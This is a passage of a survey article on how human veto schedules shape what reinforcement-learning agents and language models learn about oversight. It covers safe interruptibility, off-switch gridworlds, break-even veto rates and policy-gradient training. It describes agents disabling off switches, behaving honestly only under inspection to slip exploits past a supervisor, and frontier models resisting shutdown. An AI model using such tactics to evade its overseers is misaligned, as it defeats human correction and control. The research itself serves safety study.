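# How the frequency and predictability of human vetoes shape what an AI agent learns about oversight

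## What a veto is to a learning agent

People who supervise AI agents usually keep some power to stop them. A safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, an operator presses a robot's emergency stop, or a programmer rejects a command that a coding assistant proposes to run. Each of these is a veto, an act by which an overseer stops the agent's chosen action from taking effect. An agent that is still learning can learn from what vetoes forbid and also from their pattern (how often they come, how closely they match bad conduct, and whether it can predict them). The overseer hopes the agent will drop the unwelcome actions, but it may instead learn to get around the overseer or learn nothing from the vetoes.

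Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle what each pattern of vetoes teaches an agent. It would vary only the schedule of a human's vetoes and then measure how the agent treats oversight. The existing evidence comes from theory, simulations in which a program plays the human, and studies of related questions.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a higher numerical score. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's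 policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives some very small examples. The state is the agent's position on a board of at most ten cells by ten, plus whatever else is on the board. The actions are moves up, down, left and right. Each step subtracts 1 point. Reaching the goal cell adds 50 points and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps has a return of 40 before discounting.

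The same terms apply to language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. The state is the text or computer session so far, and an action is the next stretch of text or the next command.

In the standard reinforcement learning model, the agent always executes the action its policy chooses, which leaves no place for an overseer. Langlois and Everitt add one by letting the executed action differ from the chosen one, with a probability that can depend on the state and on the policy itself. Vetoes therefore make the policy the agent carries out different from the one it uses to choose actions.

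### Forms of veto

The simplest veto blocks an action and puts nothing in its place. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe an agent on a board with lava pits. When it tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, reports back that the agent is still where it was, and sends a reward of −200 or worse, at least as bad as the reward for entering the lava. The agent gets no sign that a person stepped in, so it can't tell the veto from a wall that carries a large penalty. It is hard to see how such an agent could learn anything about its overseer, good or bad.

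Another form of veto replaces the agent's action with a different one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys automatic safety checks. Some replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or with the output of a fail-safe controller, a role that a human could fill. Some shift the action to the nearest safe one. Others remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so it never encounters a refusal it could learn from.

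An overseer can also end the episode, as an emergency stop does, and an agent can learn from this even without a penalty. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with the penalty for a stop set to zero, while the learning algorithm treated each stop as the true end of the episode. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. An agent whose episode ends early loses the rewards that would have followed, and this loss outweighed everything else the training was meant to preserve.

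An agent can also gain from being stopped. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of zero from then on, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects a positive return and by causing it when it expects a negative one. For example, on a board that subtracts a point per step and has no goal within reach, an agent scores higher if it is stopped early.

Finally, the overseer can attach a penalty to a veto. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a scheme in which a human blocks catastrophic actions and the agent also loses reward for trying them. The comparison group got only the penalty. Agents trained that way can never reach zero catastrophes, because they have to cause some to learn that catastrophes are penalized. A penalty without a block is an audit, not a veto in the sense used here, though agents often learn similar things from both.

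Designers also choose how large the penalty is and which steps it applies to. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, penalizes the steps just before a human takes over. The penalty is largest on the last step, because earlier steps are less certain to have caused the problem. It applies only to the first few interventions in an episode, so that it does not overwhelm the task reward. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training on their two control problems. They measured task performance, and their agents could not tamper with the check.

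### Rate, accuracy and predictability

Pronovost and colleagues write a veto schedule as a function φ(s, a), the probability of a veto for each action in each state. This function describes the schedule completely, but three summaries of it are enough for most purposes.

The veto rate, the probability that a given action or episode draws a veto, is easy to measure but can mislead because it depends on the agent as much as on the overseer. Suppose an overseer stops half of all bad actions and mistakenly stops one good action in twenty. If half of the agent's actions are bad, the veto rate is 27.5%, and about one veto in eleven is mistaken. Once training has cut bad actions to a tenth of the total, the veto rate falls to 9.5%, and nearly half of the vetoes are mistaken. When only one action in a hundred is bad, about nine vetoes in ten are mistaken. The remaining vetoes therefore look more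 like noise as the agent improves, even though the overseer hasn't changed.

Accuracy is how much more likely a bad action is to be vetoed than a good one. Accuracy can be zero even when vetoes are frequent. In one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, the agent must pass a cell that halts it half of the time, regardless of what it was going to do next, so being halted teaches the agent nothing about its conduct. By design, the safety checks in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues never allow an unsafe action, but they may block a safe one because they cannot prove it is safe.

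Even perfectly accurate vetoes may convey little of the task, because a veto shows an agent what to stop but not what to do instead. Pronovost and colleagues had a simulated overseer stop the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A method that only minimised stops produced landers that stayed away from the ground and never landed.

Their paper measures how informative a veto schedule is by taking all the policies that draw the fewest possible vetoes and finding the largest difference in true return between any two of them. The smaller the difference, the more informative the schedule. If the overseer vetoes every departure from the best policy, only that policy is left and the difference is zero. If the overseer vetoes only one disastrous action in one state, many policies are left, some of them useless.

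Mistaken vetoes and missed ones do different damage. A missed veto only weakens the signal. If the overseer overlooks a share p of the occasions for a veto, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, and an agent that keeps misbehaving still gets caught eventually. A mistaken emergency stop also cuts a good episode short, so the agent never sees what would have come next. Pronovost and colleagues varied the two errors separately, using a method that combines the veto signal with an earlier, imperfect policy. With no veto errors, the lander touched down successfully 99% of the time. It still succeeded 95% of the time when the overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop. Success fell to 92% when mistaken stops occurred in 80% of episodes of normal length, and to 61% when they occurred in 99% of them. Missed stops were measured per step and mistaken ones per episode, so the two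 sets of results are not directly comparable. The study is about the closest thing to a controlled test of veto accuracy, but its overseer was a program and its lander had no way to escape the stop.

Predictability is how well the agent can tell, before it acts, whether the action will be checked or vetoed. A veto can be predictable in two ways, which an overseer should distinguish. It may be predictable from the action, because the overseer reliably refuses the same things, which amounts to a clear rule. Or it may be predictable from the circumstances, because the agent can see whether anyone is watching. In another of the gridworlds, a coin toss that the agent can see decides whether a supervisor is present, and taking a short cut loses the agent 30 points if the supervisor is there and nothing otherwise. If the toss were hidden, the expected penalty would be 15 points each time the agent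 took the short cut, but because the agent sees the result, it knows whether the penalty will be 30 or zero.

### Avoiding, ignoring and deferring

Here, avoiding a veto means only acting so that the overseer is less able to veto, while continuing the conduct that the vetoes were aimed at. Engineers who write about robots often use "learning to avoid interventions" in a good sense, to mean that the robot stops doing what made people step in. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid vetoes in the narrower sense. It can steer towards states with less oversight, by hiding or by disabling an off switch, or it can influence the check itself, for example with a policy that looks harmless to whoever inspects it.

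An agent ignores vetoes when it makes the same choices it would make if there were none. It doesn't interfere with the off switch or change its behavior, so humans keep vetoing the same actions. For some purposes this is the aim, even though it sounds like failure. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, which is called safe interruptibility.

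Deferring means leaving the decision to the overseer when the agent could act alone. Like an agent that ignores vetoes, a deferring agent leaves the off switch working, but it also gives up the conduct that draws vetoes. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, states a related standard for the off switch: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often fail this standard, even when they give something up by interfering with the button.

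All of these behaviours except deference appeared in one tiny environment that Langlois and Everitt built. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. Doing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function adds 1 in either place. Before allowing a real attempt, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

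Four learning algorithms were each trained on this a hundred times, and each gave the same result every time. Two ignored the supervisor, choosing the real task and trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor blocked them. One chose the simulation, where there was no check, and earned 1 point. The last behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, earning 3 points. None learned to work honestly in reality, which would have earned 2 points.

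Anyone who watched that last agent only in simulation would have called it deferential. So the three words describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different motives. A motive here is whatever the behaviour depends on, so that changing it would change the behaviour, and it need not be mental. Three agents might all take the approved action and leave the switch alone for different reasons. The first does so because the alternative gives a lower average reward. The second has a habit left over from training in which it never came across the switch. The third treats a veto as evidence about what the human wants, an idea that the theory of assistance games develops. If somebody removes the penalty, the first goes back to the forbidden action and the third still avoids it, but we can't predict what the second will do when it finds the switch.

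*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that many different motivations lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Training therefore cannot separate them by behaviour alone. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use.

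Resistance to shutdown is as ambiguous as obedience. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen language models, several of which, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. This behaviour is avoidance, but it need not reflect self-preservation. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar environment and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. A model with a strong drive to survive would presumably have kept resisting, though the investigation was brief and covered a single test environment.

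### A small model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the rate and accuracy of vetoes affect an agent that can escape them.

A good action is worth v to the agent and a bad one v + g, so g is the temptation. A veto costs the agent L, whether through a penalty, lost time or the lost remainder of an episode. Bad actions draw a veto with probability p_bad and good ones with probability p_good. The agent can also disable oversight at a cost d, after which no vetoes come. For a single decision it has three options worth considering:

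| What the agent does | Expected return | With g = 2, L = 10, p_bad = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complies: takes the good action and leaves oversight alone | v − p_good·L | v − 10·p_good |
| Takes the bad action and risks the veto | v + g − p_bad·L | v − 3 |
| Disables oversight and takes the bad action | v + g − d | v + 2 − d |

Complying is at least as good as both alternatives when two conditions hold:

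(p_bad − p_good)·L ≥ g

d ≥ g + p_good·L

The left side of the first condition is accuracy multiplied by the loss from a veto, and it must exceed the temptation. The second condition sets a minimum penalty for escape, equal to the temptation plus the loss that mistaken vetoes cause an agent that behaves well.

Mistaken vetoes weaken the agent's incentive to choose good actions and strengthen its incentive to disable oversight. If the overseer stops 5% of good actions by mistake, the first condition holds, with an expected reward of 4.5 for the good action and 2 for the bad one. Disabling oversight must then reduce the agent's reward by at least 2.5 to be unattractive. At 20%, the good action's expected reward falls to 3, so the first condition still holds, but disabling oversight must reduce the reward by at least 4. At 30%, the two expected rewards are equal. Above that, the bad action has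 the higher expected reward, even though the overseer still catches half of all bad actions.

Even if the agent had no temptation (g = 0), mistaken vetoes at 20% would still give it a reason to disable oversight whenever it would lose less than 2 by doing so.

Vetoing more often has mixed effects. Doubling both veto probabilities, from 0.5 and 0.05 to 1 and 0.1, doubles the incentive to behave from 4.5 to 9, but it also raises the minimum penalty needed to deter escape from 2.5 to 3. Only an overseer who never stops a good action can veto more often without adding to the motive to escape. Doubling L instead gives the same figures, because each probability appears in the conditions only multiplied by L.

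An agent also gains more from disabling oversight when it has more decisions ahead of it. If disabling oversight once frees the agent for the next hundred decisions, d has to be a hundred times as large to deter it (ignoring discounting). An off switch that is a nuisance to disable may therefore deter an agent with a single task but not one that will run for a long time.

The agent's behavior also depends on whether it can predict when the overseer is looking. Suppose the overseer looks at a random half of the agent's actions and, among those, stops every bad action and a tenth of the good ones. The average veto rates are still 0.5 for bad actions and 0.05 for good ones. If the agent cannot tell when the overseer is looking, it does best to comply, for a return of v − 0.5 per decision. If it can tell, it will comply when observed and take the bad action otherwise, so under the same veto schedule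 half of its actions will be bad and its average return will be v + 0.5.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a larger model related to this one, in which the agent can also make itself indispensable or influence its overseers, and a failed attempt to remove them provokes a harsher response. In the small model, such risks must be included in d. Clark explicitly assumes, as the small model must, that the agent sees no corrective value in a veto, either as evidence about its goal or as a way of catching its own mistakes. An agent that does see such value may count vetoes as a benefit overall, which would give it a reason to keep the overseer.

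The small model also assumes an agent that maximises return and already knows the probabilities. A learning agent has to estimate p_bad and p_good from the vetoes it encounters, and it has to come across the off switch by chance before it can learn to disable it regularly. Some learning algorithms also don't maximise the return that the agent actually gets once an overseer changes its actions. Two of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt trained kept choosing an exploit that lost them 3 points nearly every time, although honest work would have earned them 2, and no adjustment of g, L or d would explain that.

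## Which learning rules ignore interruptions and which learn to avoid them

How an agent responds to vetoes depends heavily on its learning rule, the formula that uses each experience to update its policy. Given the same task, rewards and overseer, one agent can learn to avoid the overseer while another, with a different rule, learns as though nobody could stop it. Much of the difference comes from one term in the formula, which estimates what will happen after the agent's next step.

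### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The designers want the robot to fetch boxes, but a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors.

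Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world around it. An interruption scheme has three parts. The trigger, I, gives the probability that an interruption should start in the current situation. It might be 1 when someone has pressed the stop button or a sensor detects a cliff edge, and 0 otherwise. The number θ_t is the probability that the trigger takes effect at time t. The interruption policy, π^INT, then picks the agent's actions, for example by backing away from the cliff. In state s, the agent therefore follows a mixture of two policies:

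INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ_t·I(s)·π^INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t·I(s))·π(a | s)

θ_t is the probability that pressing the button works, not how often people press it. If θ_t is 0.9, one press in ten does nothing.

By their definition, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To check this, let the agent run with interruptions up to time t. Then compare two expected returns from that point on, both without further interruptions: the return of the agent's own policy, π, and that of the best possible policy, π*. The gap between them must shrink to zero:

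V^π*(history up to t) − V^π(history up to t) → 0 as t → ∞

This has to hold for every trigger and every interruption policy, given a suitable sequence θ_t that approaches 1. A weaker version only requires the average gap over time to vanish. The sequence must approach 1 because people need a button that works. It has to stay below 1 during learning because an agent that people always stop in some situation never finds out what else it could have done there.

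The off switch isn't part of the definition. A safely interruptible agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it would gain nothing in a world without interruptions. If the shortest route to its goal ran across the switch, the agent would take that route and disable the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong also show that earning the most reward under interruptions can conflict with safe interruptibility. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step on a route through a second state, where an interruption forces it to take an action worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the route is worth 2 without interruptions and staying put is worth 1.8. Once interruptions succeed at least half of the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent that maximises reward stays put. It then avoids all of its overseer's interruptions without disabling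 anything, and making them more reliable does not change its behaviour.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Both algorithms move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

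Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a_next)]

The maximum in the first line runs over all actions a′ available in s′. In the second line, a_next is the action the agent carries out next. The difference is minor without an overseer, since an agent that has finished exploring picks the best action anyway, but when there is an overseer, a_next may be the overseer's choice.

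The warehouse robot shows the effect. To keep the calculation short, we treat each trip as a separate episode, set γ to 0.9 and ignore random exploration. The overseer replaces "carry" with "shut down" on half of the trips.

1. Outside, the two actions have separate entries in the table. On dry trips, both algorithms move the entry for "carry" towards 1. On wet trips, the robot carries out "shut down", so they move that entry towards 0 and leave the entry for "carry" alone.
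2. Indoors, each algorithm must value "go outside", which earns nothing by itself. Q-learning uses the best entry for the next state, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather. Sarsa uses the entry for whatever happened next, so its target is 0.9 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.45.
3. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6 to both. The Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

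If the overseer stops a fraction q of the trips, Sarsa values going outside at 0.9 × (1 − q), and the robot stays indoors once q exceeds one third. Q-learning's estimate does not depend on q.

Orseau and Armstrong prove more generally that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring enough, and that Sarsa does not meet even the weaker definition of safe interruptibility. A small change, which they call Safe Sarsa, fixes this by updating with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the agent carried out. The proofs assume a finite set of states, a way to get from any state to any other, bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning rates. The paper also assumes that the designers chose the right reward.

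They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. A modified version meets the weaker definition, which is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist shutdown. The result shows only that a designer could build such an agent, not that ordinary training would produce one.

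Q-learning's ability to ignore interruptions also depends on how it is implemented. When Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on a grid with an off switch, they had to make it learn from the action the interruption imposed rather than the one the agent had proposed. Otherwise, the lost reward would have counted against the agent's own choice. They also turned off a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before estimating the rest. When it summed rewards over three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid a modification of its behaviour that Q-learning should ignore.

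### How much interruption the theorem allows

The frequency of interruptions matters in the Q-learning theorem because of its exploration condition. The agent's own policy must eventually settle on the actions with the highest estimated values, but even with interruptions, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

The robot example shows why. If people stop the robot on every trip and the button never fails, the entry for "carry" stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, Q-learning values going outside at 0, and the robot stays indoors just as the Sarsa robot does. If the starting value is high, the robot keeps going out and people keep bringing it back inside.

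Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that satisfy the condition. In one of them, on the n-th visit to a state, the agent acts at random with probability c/√n and the button fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With both constants at 1, the button fails one time in ten by the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred by the ten-thousandth. Over those 10,000 visits, the agent gets about 200 turns without interruption and acts at random on about ten of them. The proof requires only that the number of these uninterrupted random turns grow without limit, which it does. If the probability of button failure shrank as 1/n instead, the agent could expect fewer than three such turns in a state over an endless training run, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

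Another of their schedules depends only on the time t, and the button fails with probability c′/log t. With c′ = 1, it still fails about one time in fourteen after a million steps, a rate few factories would accept. The paper leaves open whether the reliability could rise faster.

In practice the condition is often easier to meet than this suggests. The formula contains the product θ_t·I(s), so if people interrupt only some of the time in a given state, the agent can explore on the remaining occasions even with a perfect button. The hardest case for this theorem is a perfectly predictable veto, one that the agent's situation fully determines. Banning an action without exception has a similar effect. The agent never carries out the action, so a Q-learner gets no evidence of its value, and whether it stops proposing the action depends on its initial value estimate.

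Predictable interruptions also call for a different kind of agent. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. It shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it plans as though nobody will interrupt it. They leave this case to future work.

### Modified actions and four objectives

Langlois and Everitt generalise this analysis with a model called a modified-action Markov decision process, in which P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. P_A depends on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who looks at what the agent would do in other states before allowing it to act.

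Several definitions of a learning algorithm's objective are equivalent in the standard model, but not once an overseer can change the agent's actions.

| Objective | How the algorithm judges the future | Algorithm tested | Effect of vetoes on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | By the best available next action | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | By a next action drawn from the agent's own policy | Virtual Sarsa (the same idea as Safe Sarsa) | None |
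| Empirical policy value | By the next action actually carried out | Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | The agent avoids states where vetoes will come later |
| Reward maximisation | By the total return of the whole policy | Evolution strategies | The agent avoids such states and can also shape its policy to get past the check |

With either of the first two objectives, the best policy is the one that would be best if nobody changed the agent's actions. The third accounts for vetoes of later actions but not of the current one. It can also have no solution. In one example, the environment replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. The action looks best as long as the agent might choose something else, but the replacement makes it look bad once the agent always chooses it, so no policy is stable.

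Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa on-policy. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation. An algorithm's response to vetoes can be predicted from its objective but not from whether it is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are all on-policy, yet Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning, while the other two behave differently from it and from each other.

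Their Simulation-Oversight environment, the task with the simulated check described earlier, separates the objectives. (Honest work earns 2 points in reality and 0 in simulation, the exploit adds 1, and an abort earns −3.) The agent's choice between the two settings goes wrong one time in ten, which guarantees some experience of both. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs:

| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
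|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

(The returns in the last column follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten error. Choosing reality and working honestly would earn 1.8.)

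The update rules explain the pattern. When the supervisor aborts a task, Q-learning lowers its estimate for "abort" but leaves "exploit" at 3, the value it would have if it went through. The agent then judges reality by this highest estimate and gets caught again. Empirical Sarsa judges reality by what happens there, an abort worth −3, so it moves to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. But it still picks the exploit whenever it lands in reality, because its update rule doesn't account for the veto of the current action. Evolution strategies try variations of whole policies and keep those with the highest return. They needed far more experience than the other algorithms, but learned that behaving honestly in simulation gets the exploit past the supervisor.

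The first three algorithms all started out working honestly in reality because of the order in which the software broke ties. They scored close to 2 points per episode this way, but training then led them to behavior that earned fewer points.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four learning rules, even though they earn the least reward, because their failed attempts to exploit the flaw in the reward function make it obvious to the overseer. This advantage depends on someone watching, since all four policies exploit the flaw if nobody stops them. An overseer who stopped watching after a quiet period would therefore be making a mistake with any of them.

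### The break-even veto rate for an off switch

Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid is simple enough that we can calculate when evading a veto earns the agent more points. The agent has to cross a warehouse, gaining 50 points for reaching the goal and losing 1 for each step. The direct path leads through a cell that freezes the agent half of the time, and a frozen agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct path disables the interruption.

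The demonstration runs in their code give the returns. The direct path takes 8 steps and earns 42. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. A frozen agent ends with −100. If the interruption comes with probability q, an agent that maximises its expected return prefers the button when

42·(1 − q) − 100·q < 38, that is, when q > 4/142 ≈ 2.8%

The detour earns more on average than the direct path if the overseer freezes the agent on more than about one trip in 36. At the actual rate of one in two, the direct path earns −29 on average and the detour earns 38.

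In the small model, the break-even rate for an agent with no temptation to misbehave is the number of points it loses by evading a veto divided by the number it loses by suffering one. Both losses matter as much as the frequency of vetoes. If an interruption lasted only ten steps before the agent could continue, the agent would lose 10 points instead of 142, and the break-even rate would rise to 40%. Discounting also raises the rate, because much of the 142-point loss comes late. With the 1% discount per step that the learners in these experiments used, the rate for that loss is about 5%. An overseer who has to interrupt often could therefore weaken the incentive to evade by keeping interruptions short.

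Predictability removes the threshold. If the agent could tell at the start of a trip whether an interruption awaited it, it would take the direct path on safe trips and go to the button on the others, for an average return of 42 − 4q. This beats always going direct at any veto rate above zero. The code contains a warning that the grid's safety score would rate such an agent as perfectly safe, because the score leaves out episodes with a scheduled interruption.

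The limited experiments agree with the theory. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow left the button alone, whereas A2C, which adjusts its policy directly to increase reward, learned to press it. In a slightly altered grid, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left the button alone, although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between the two strategies during training. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it. But both teams kept the interruption rate at 50%, far above the break-even point. The code lets a user set any rate, so it would be easy to test whether learners change their behaviour near 3% or 5%.

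The form of the veto also seems to matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulated agent, the "child", that can switch off its overseer, the "mother". The paper derives a break-even point for this world too, where the child's reward for care is about 82% of the reward from its own pursuits. Below that point, the child gets more reward by switching her off. In one test, children whose mother stopped them switched her off frequently in all five runs of each version, while those whose mother corrected them almost never did. This is only one simulated world with a few runs, but it suggests that an overseer who redirects an agent gives it less reason to escape oversight than one who halts it.

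### Agents that ignore vetoes also ignore damage

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another gridworld, the agent passes a flask of whisky on its way to a pot of gold worth 50 points. Drinking the whisky adds 5 points, but afterwards 90% of its moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold and would do better to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version of this grid and found the reverse of the off-switch results. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which had left the button alone, drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which had pressed the button, avoided the whisky. Leike and colleagues had seen the same split in one agent, Rainbow, which drank the whisky with its original update but learned to avoid it when they replaced that update with Sarsa's.

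These algorithms do not distinguish the whisky from the overseer, since both replace the agent's chosen actions with others. Q-learning values the state after drinking as though the agent could still reliably carry out the best action available there. For the same reason, a robot trained this way would ignore both a person holding its arm and the wear in its own motors.

Designers can get both cases right by choosing which action the agent records. If it records the action it proposed, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the action it carried out, it ignores the modification. This works only when the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in the current state, so it doesn't work with a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy. Designers must also know in advance which changes to the agent's actions will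 come from an overseer and which from damage.

### Which objective language-model training resembles

The algorithms behind today's language models belong to a family that Orseau and Armstrong left open. *HTPO* (2026) describes current reinforcement learning for language models as mostly based on policy gradients, which change a policy directly in the direction of higher reward and go back to an algorithm called REINFORCE. In the version given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model answers a prompt x with a text y and receives a reward R(x, y). Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

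(R(x, y) − b(x))·∇ log π(y | x)

where b(x) is a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. Answers that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so.

This formula has no term for the best next action, or for a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. It scores a whole text by the reward that text received. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise describes the aim as maximising expected reward, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the gradient matches that of classical policy-gradient methods, with one reward for the whole sequence. Trainers often use a word-by-word formula instead. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), this formula approximates the reward of the full sequence as long as the model stays close to the version that wrote the answers.

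Of the four objectives, this is closest to reward maximisation, under which evolution strategies learned to look honest in simulation. None of these works deals with vetoes, so this comparison is an inference. If it holds, a coding assistant whose refused commands lead to unfinished tasks and lower rewards would learn to get fewer refusals by any means it happens to try, whether proposing better commands or wording a bad one so that the reviewer lets it through. The closest experimental support is that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. The inference covers only vetoes that occur during training and affect the reward.

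How a learning rule responds to interruptions also depends on which action its update uses. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a small problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment tended to carry out whichever actions the policy made least probable. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, worse than Q-learning at −0.46 and far below evolution strategies at 0.55. They left the explanation to future work, but a likely one is that the update used the probability of the action carried out, not the one the policy chose, and so no longer pointed towards higher reward.

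*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) avoids this problem. It trains a controller for uncrewed aircraft with PPO, a policy-gradient method also common for language models, while a supervisor takes over at random times. The aircraft carries out the supervisor's action, but the update uses the probability of the action the agent proposed. The case is similar when an overseer refuses a language model's command, because the model's own words stay in the record. If the overseer rewrote the command and the trainer treated the new text as the model's own, the result would be closer to the three-action problem and harder to predict.

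In GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, the rarer vetoes are, the more heavily each one counts against the answer that drew it. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose vetoed answers score 0, all others score 1, and the overseer vetoes a share q of the group. Each vetoed answer then gets a weight of −√((1 − q)/q) and each of the others gets √(q/(1 − q)). If the overseer vetoes one answer in eight, that answer gets −2.6 and the rest get about 0.4 each. If half are vetoed, the weights are −1 and 1. If all are vetoed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The effects of random vetoes cancel out on average, but if some answers can escape the vetoes, training favours those answers.

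A model can only learn an evasion that it sometimes tries, and language models may not recognise an off switch at all. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the off-switch grid to four models as text, without explaining the goal or the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the 42 that the direct path earns. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the interruption froze it there, it concluded that it had picked the item up. GPT-4.1-mini scored −46, which in episodes of at most 50 steps means that it hardly ever reached the goal. Neither score is much evidence of how the model would treat an overseer it recognised.

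Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four of the other grids. Training raised the models' visible reward but not their hidden safety scores, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before finding the safe one. The researchers did not train any model on the off-switch grid, where a policy-gradient learner should start pressing the button once the veto rate passes the break-even point.

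## Ways to keep interruptions out of what the agent learns

Developers rarely choose a learning rule based on how it handles vetoes, and the policy-gradient methods used on language models, unlike Q-learning, are sensitive to interruptions. Developers can also keep the rule and change what goes into it, by rewarding the agent for interrupted work, deleting the interrupted experience, or training towards a goal that interruptions don't affect. They hope that with any of these changes, an agent stopped once a day will learn the same behaviour as one stopped every minute.

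### Paying for lost reward

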